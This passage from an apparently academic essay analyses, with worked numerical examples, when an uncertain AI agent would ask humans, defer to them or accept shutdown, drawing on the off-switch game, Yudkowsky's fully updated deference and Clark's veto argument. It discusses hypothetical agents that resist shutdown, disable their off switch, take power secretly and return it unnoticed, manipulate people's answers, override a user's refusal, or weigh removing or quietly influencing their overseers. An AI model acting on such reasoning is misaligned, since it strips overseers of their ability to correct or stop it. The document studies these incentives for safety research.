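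Turner's count is still 18 to 6 if the rewards are 0, 1, 50 and 1,000. But if shutdown has the highest reward, staying on now loses the robot 950. Asking is worth 237.5, or 24 per cent of the range from the lowest reward to the highest, compared with 8 per cent before. By design, the theorem doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so it can show that asking has some value but not how much.

The value of asking also depends heavily on whether the robot can learn more later. If it has to ask now or never, every option has the same average reward before it hears the answer, which is 2.5 in the first example. Asking guarantees a reward of 4, so the answer is worth 1.5, six times as much as when the robot could wait.

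The cost of acquiring power changes the picture again. In the earlier model with random values between 0 and 1, refraining leads to one outcome, and acquiring lets the agent choose the best of *m* others at a cost of *c*. If the agent will learn which of them is best once it has the power, an answer beforehand is worth the following:

| Outcomes to choose from | No cost | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.3 | Cost 0.5 |
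|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.080 | 0.087 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.120 |

With no cost, the value of asking is 1/((m + 1)(m + 2)), which shrinks rapidly as power brings more options. An agent offered 100 outcomes at no cost has almost no reason to ask. If the power costs 0.5, the same agent would gain more than a thousand times as much from an answer, because without one it would be nearly indifferent between taking the power and declining it. The objection that power has costs therefore affects the value of asking most when the power on offer is large.

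If what counts as power depends on the goal, as Gallow objects, then even an agent that is certain it wants power also has a reason to ask what its goal is. Suppose an agent must choose between the warehouse of computing hardware and the trust of two villages, and thinks it equally likely that it should find a prime number or settle the villages' dispute. Compared with the trust, the hardware raises its chance of success by 70 percentage points if the goal is to find the prime and lowers it by 70 if the goal is to settle the dispute. Learning the goal before choosing therefore raises its chance of success by an average of 35 percentage points.

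### Stakes and a common scale

An agent's reason to ask can depend more on the stakes than on how many of its hypotheses agree. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that acquiring power would gain it 1, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a hypothesis on which acquiring would be a loss:

| Size of the possible loss | Choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acquire | 0.01 |
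| 50 | Acquire | 0.50 |
| 99 | Either | 0.99 |
| 200 | Refrain | 0.99 |

When the possible loss is 1, the agent acquires power by default, and asking only removes a 1 per cent chance of a small mistake. When the loss is 200, the agent refrains by default, and if it asks, it will very likely learn that it can safely go ahead. A loss larger than 200 wouldn't make asking any more valuable, because the agent would already avoid that loss by refraining.

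These comparisons assume that a unit of value means the same thing under every hypothesis. We can't tell from a settled agent's choices whether it does, because multiplying all the agent's utilities by a positive number leaves its preferences between acts unchanged, as Gallow notes in his proof. If we divide the utilities of the 1 per cent hypothesis by 200, the same act is still best under each hypothesis, but a loss of 200 becomes a loss of 1, and the value of asking falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

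*The Off-Switch Game* assumes a common scale, because it describes the robot's uncertainty as a range of possible values for a single number. Tarsney puts all utilities between 0 and 1, which is harmless when each agent has only one utility function. Rescaling the utilities under each hypothesis to run from 0 to 1 would give an uncertain agent a common scale, but a hypothesis on which little matters would then have as much at stake as one on which a great deal does.

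Whether asking has any value doesn't depend on the scale. Multiplying by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss, so it doesn't change whether hypotheses agree about power. The conclusion that asking is worthless under inclusion therefore holds whatever the scale, but the sizes in the tables would change with it.

### Answers to narrower questions

So far, a single answer has told the agent which whole utility function is right. People usually answer narrower questions, such as whether it would be bad if a certain river ran dry. Under Gallow's independence condition, an answer about one world tells the agent nothing about any other. Suppose again that acquiring and refraining could each lead to any of 100 equally likely worlds. There are then 200 worlds to ask about, and the formula for normal distributions gives the value of learning the scores of some of them:

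| Worlds the agent learns about | Value of the answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004σ |
| 50 | 0.028σ |
| 200 | 0.056σ |

A quarter of the answers provide half the value, but a single answer is worth very little. The answers would help with the agent's next decision only if that decision involved some of the same worlds.

Human values are correlated across outcomes. Someone who minds one river running dry will probably mind others running dry too, so an answer about one plan bears on many others. In the extreme case where all 100 worlds that acquiring could lead to have the same score, one question about any of them is worth 0.4σ, a hundred times as much as under independence.

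But similarity also reduces the value of asking when it is between the outcomes of the two acts rather than among the outcomes of one. If acquiring and refraining each lead with certainty to a single world, and the scores of those two worlds have a correlation of 0.9, the value of asking falls from 0.56σ to 0.18σ. An agent choosing between two similar computing centres therefore has less reason to ask than one choosing between a computing centre and a forest.

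## When an agent with conflicting hypotheses would still not ask

If some of an agent's hypotheses favour acquiring power and others don't, the agent would benefit from a free and truthful answer. But answers take time and can be wrong, and the agent may have other ways of finding out.

Acquiring the computing centre would gain the agent 10 units if diseases matter and 6 if theorems matter, but lose it 4 if the forest matters, because the centre's machines would drain the forest's river. If the three are equally likely, the average is a gain of 4. Asking first raises the average to 5.33, because the agent would leave the centre alone if the answer were the forest. The answer is therefore worth 1.33 units to the agent.

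### When asking takes too long

The agent won't ask if the delay or the adviser's fee costs it more than 1.33. It also won't ask if there is more than a 25 per cent chance that someone else takes the centre while it waits, since three-quarters of 5.33 is 4. These limits shrink quickly as the agent becomes more confident that it should acquire the centre. In this table, diseases and theorems share the remaining probability equally:

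| Probability of the forest | Value of asking | Highest acceptable risk of losing the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.5% |

This problem arises only for an agent that would acquire the centre if it couldn't ask. If the forest hypothesis meant a loss of 40 instead of 4, the agent would refrain by default, so it would lose nothing by waiting, even if the centre went to someone else in the meantime. Free advice would still be worth waiting for, however urgent the decision. Urgency therefore discourages asking mainly in agents already inclined to take power.

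### Taking power first and asking afterwards

An agent in a hurry could acquire the centre now, ask afterwards, and give the centre back if the answer is the forest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise a similar possibility as an important limitation of their off-switch game, in which the robot can learn about its objective only from the person who controls the switch. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

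Suppose that taking the centre and returning it loses *k* units if the forest is what matters, and that asking first loses *c* units through delay. Acquiring first is then worth 5.33 − *k*/3 and asking first is worth 5.33 − *c*, so the agent does better to acquire first if *k* is less than 3*c*. If the delay loses 0.2 units, for instance, the agent asks first unless the loss from taking the centre and returning it would be less than 0.6.

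The objections from cost give reasons to think that *k* is large. Giving the centre back may not restore the owners' trust, and the river may not recover when the machines stop. In Gallow's grand worlds, taking the centre and returning it is also a different history from never taking it, and the agent may care about the difference. Taking power can also make the answer unreliable, because frightened people may tell the agent whatever they think will make it give up that power.

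If the owners lend the agent the centre and can take it back, most of these drawbacks are much smaller, and acquiring first is also less worrying. The dangerous exception is an agent that expects to take power secretly and return it before anyone notices.

### Mistaken answers

The basic result of the off-switch game assumes a person who always judges the robot's plans correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider one who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If a plan is worth *U* to her, she allows it with this probability:

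1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

When β is close to zero she almost never makes a mistake, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. We can apply this to the computing centre by supposing that the agent proposes to acquire it and then does whatever the person decides:

| β | Chance she allows a loss of 4 | Chance she blocks a gain of 10 | Value of deferring to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.33 |
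| 2 | 12% | 1% | 5.06 |
| 5 | 31% | 12% | 4.06 |
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 3.19 |

Acquiring the centre without asking is worth 4, so the agent still defers when β is 5 but not when it is 10.

For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general result:

Value of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × P(C)

This is measured against the best the robot could do without her. *s* is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions track the plan's value. The second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If she decides by tossing a coin, *s* is zero and the robot loses half of |μ| on average by waiting.

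One example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain of a plan's value gains nothing from anyone's judgement, and defers only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion: if the person's rationality is limited, a robot might leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

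### Listening without deferring

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* how little error it takes to stop a confident agent from deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice always answers correctly, she has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 45 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once.

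Now suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she is lying or deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Above that threshold, Rob does better to book without asking.

This is consistent with Good's theorem about free evidence, which is about an agent that hears the answer and then chooses for itself. An agent that *defers* has to do what Alice decides. But if Rob keeps the choice, her answer may make no difference. With an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would conclude after a "no" that there was still a 16 per cent chance she would like the hotel. Booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob would book it anyway.

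The computing centre example works the same way. If the adviser is equally likely to err in either direction, the agent ignores a "no" once the error rate exceeds 20 per cent. If the agent has only 1 per cent confidence in the forest, that threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent.

Neth accepts that ignoring Alice can be reasonable if Rob has good grounds for its confidence. But people wanted the machine to be uncertain about its goal partly because they couldn't specify that goal correctly, and specifying its starting probabilities may be just as hard. A machine with badly chosen probabilities could do something irreversible over everyone's objections, or without consulting anyone.

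He also doubts that AI agents will always value learning. The theorem's condition that an agent expects to draw the right conclusion is hard to meet, because computing the correct revision of its probabilities is intractable in general. An agent that sees any chance of revising them wrongly will, in some situation, do better to refuse free evidence. An agent that cares especially about worst cases may also refuse, because the evidence might mislead it. These results mean that agents can't be guaranteed to accept free evidence, but they don't show that refusals would be common. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of misreading the adviser would still ask about the river, because asking is worthwhile up to a 20 per cent chance of misreading.

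Even a person who never makes a mistake can be a poor judge of a plan if the agent knows something she doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant wants to run code that deletes some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. Each possibility is equally likely. On version 1.0, old code is worth 3, and modern code is worth −5 because it crashes the computer. If the assistant asks every time, the user on version 1.0 always says no, since running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and she misses the cases in which the code would have worked.

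The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. A user on version 1.0 then gets the benefit of old code and can still prevent a crash. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make a fully informed choice, and asking would have no downside. So an agent may need to explain its plan as well as ask permission for it.

### Influencing the answer

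An agent that can influence an answer may not want an honest one. Suppose it could get people to say "diseases" whatever they valued. If their answer is only evidence of what the agent should do, influencing it is pointless, because the agent would hear the same answer under every hypothesis and learn nothing. Its expected gain would return to 4, compared with 5.33 from an honest answer.

But if the agent's goal is whatever people end up telling it to do, getting them to say "diseases" secures a gain of 10. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) gives that name to the problem of an agent influencing which values it will come to have. Neth raises a related worry that Rob might try to change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Her answer could then be accurate by the time she gives it.

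### Nothing left to learn

An agent's hypotheses can still conflict when it has no more evidence to gather. It then has nothing left to ask, so it chooses the action that does best on average across them. In the river example, it takes the computing centre despite a one in three chance that this is a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to using uncertainty to keep machines under control. An AI is considering three utility functions and believes that people know which is right. Suppose it would achieve 1 by pursuing the right one and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, while people would achieve 0.6 without it. If the AI had to guess, it would expect to achieve only a third, so it would let people switch it off. But it could achieve close to 1 by staying on, learning from people which function is right, and then pursuing that one, so it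 has a reason to resist being switched off.

This AI may ask people many questions, but once it has the answers, it has no reason to defer to them. Making it believe that it can't learn from people wouldn't help, because it would then have no reason to think that their decision to switch it off reflected the right utility function.

Yudkowsky assumes that the remaining hypotheses differ so much that no single outcome is nearly the best for all of them. He does not say that they agree about acquiring resources. The AI resists shutdown because it expects staying on to learn to produce a better result, on average, than people would achieve without it. The objections from cost could change that. If avoiding shutdown took 0.5 off its result in the example, it would expect at most 0.5 and would do better to let people take over.

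Yudkowsky adds that an AI that can foresee that it will stop deferring already has a reason to resist. This is more plausible for acts that protect its ability to pursue an answer later than for acts that pursue one now, since it hasn't learned the answer yet. This step therefore relies on something close to instrumental convergence about survival, though not about resources.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied in an exchange published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that "keep observing" is itself a plan that people might reject. An uncertain AI would therefore propose it and wait for their decision, unless it was already certain what they would say. Russell saw no problem with continuing to observe if that were guaranteed to be harmless.

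The exchange also discussed an AI that thinks people want the universe full of paperclips or staples and is unsure only about the details. Russell objected that the AI would settle on such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He also thought a very slightly mistaken goal could still leave people far better off than they would be without the AI. Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops investigating when further information is no longer worth the effort of getting it, even if it is still uncertain. He expected that by then its average goal would be far from human values under any rule anyone now knows how to write.

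They disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a mistaken view of human values that no evidence would correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which errors in the reward function remove an AI's incentive to obey shutdown commands. A simple case arises if we leave the forest off the agent's list of hypotheses. Acquiring the computing centre is then better under both that remain, so the agent has to treat any objection as a mistake. Asking more people wouldn't help, because no answer could raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero.

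### Clark's argument about human override

In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to establish a reason for an agent to resist human control without saying how common different goals are. He calls people's power to stop or redirect an agent their veto. Suppose an agent would achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody intervened, and there is a 10 per cent chance of an intervention that would reduce this to 50. The agent expects to achieve 95 units, but would expect 97.5 if the chance fell to 5 per cent. Clark concludes that a settled agent has a reason to prefer a world in which people are less likely to use their veto, other things being equal.

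He limits this to goals that require the agent to keep running with the same objective for some time but don't require people to exist and do well. The agent must also expect interventions to harm its goal on average and see no value in them as corrections. He replies to Gallow that the conclusion follows from these conditions, so it doesn't depend on any distribution over goals.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Gallow's question. Under Gallow's randomly drawn desires, Sia is as likely to prefer a future in which people intervene as one in which they don't. So for half of her possible desires, an intervention isn't a loss and Clark's argument doesn't apply. To say that *most* agents would want a weaker veto, we would still need to know how many have goals that meet Clark's conditions. Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic", meaning true almost by definition.

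Clark's conditions are still informative about machines that people build, because many assigned tasks need the machine to keep running. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent *or cause* a shutdown button being pressed. Clark treats this as a precedent for his claim, but his conditions exclude agents that prefer that the button be pressed.

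An agent that is certain of its goal may also want people to supervise it. If the chess robot expects its engineers to catch faults that would lose it more games than their interruptions do, it gains from their supervision. Clark therefore requires a settled agent to be confident in its competence as well as its goal, which is a much stronger condition than confidence in its goal alone.

Even when the argument applies, the incentive can be too weak to act on. Clark compares the ways an agent might respond, including accepting the veto, influencing the people who hold it and removing them. Ignoring anything people supply that the agent would lose, he calculates the gain from trying to weaken the veto as:

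qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

The attempt succeeds with probability *q*, in which case the agent recovers Δ. The agent gives up *c* to make the attempt, and with probability *p* the attempt provokes an intervention that makes the agent lose *d′* instead of the *d* it would otherwise expect to lose.

In the example, *d* is 5. Suppose removing the people in charge uses up 1 unit, has a 60 per cent chance of recovering all 5 units, and otherwise loses the agent everything. The attempt has an expected value of −36. Quiet influence might use up 0.5 units and have an even chance of recovering 3, with a 1 per cent chance of provoking a loss of 60, for an expected value of 0.4. Clark's argument doesn't include these numbers, so we can't use it to predict which response an agent would choose.

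Clark accepts that the incentive can reverse for an agent that is uncertain about its objective, because a veto may prevent a mistake. This follows from the off-switch game if, as he puts it, the agent's uncertainty is well founded and the person's decisions are a good enough guide to the objective. He adds that the agent might still disable its switch if it could learn the same things elsewhere. He is less confident that the agent would let people *change* its objective, because a person might rewrite the rule by which it learns what to value, and its present rule could count that as a loss.

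Uncertainty alone doesn't give an agent a reason to let people veto its actions. In the river example, the agent benefits from a veto as long as the person makes the wrong decision less than 20 per cent of the time. But in the original computing centre example, acquiring the centre gains the agent 10, 6 or 2, depending on which goal is right, so a veto can never prevent a mistake. If people blocked the acquisition 5 per cent of the time, the agent would lose 0.3 on average. It would therefore prefer that nobody could stop it, even though it didn't know which goal was right.
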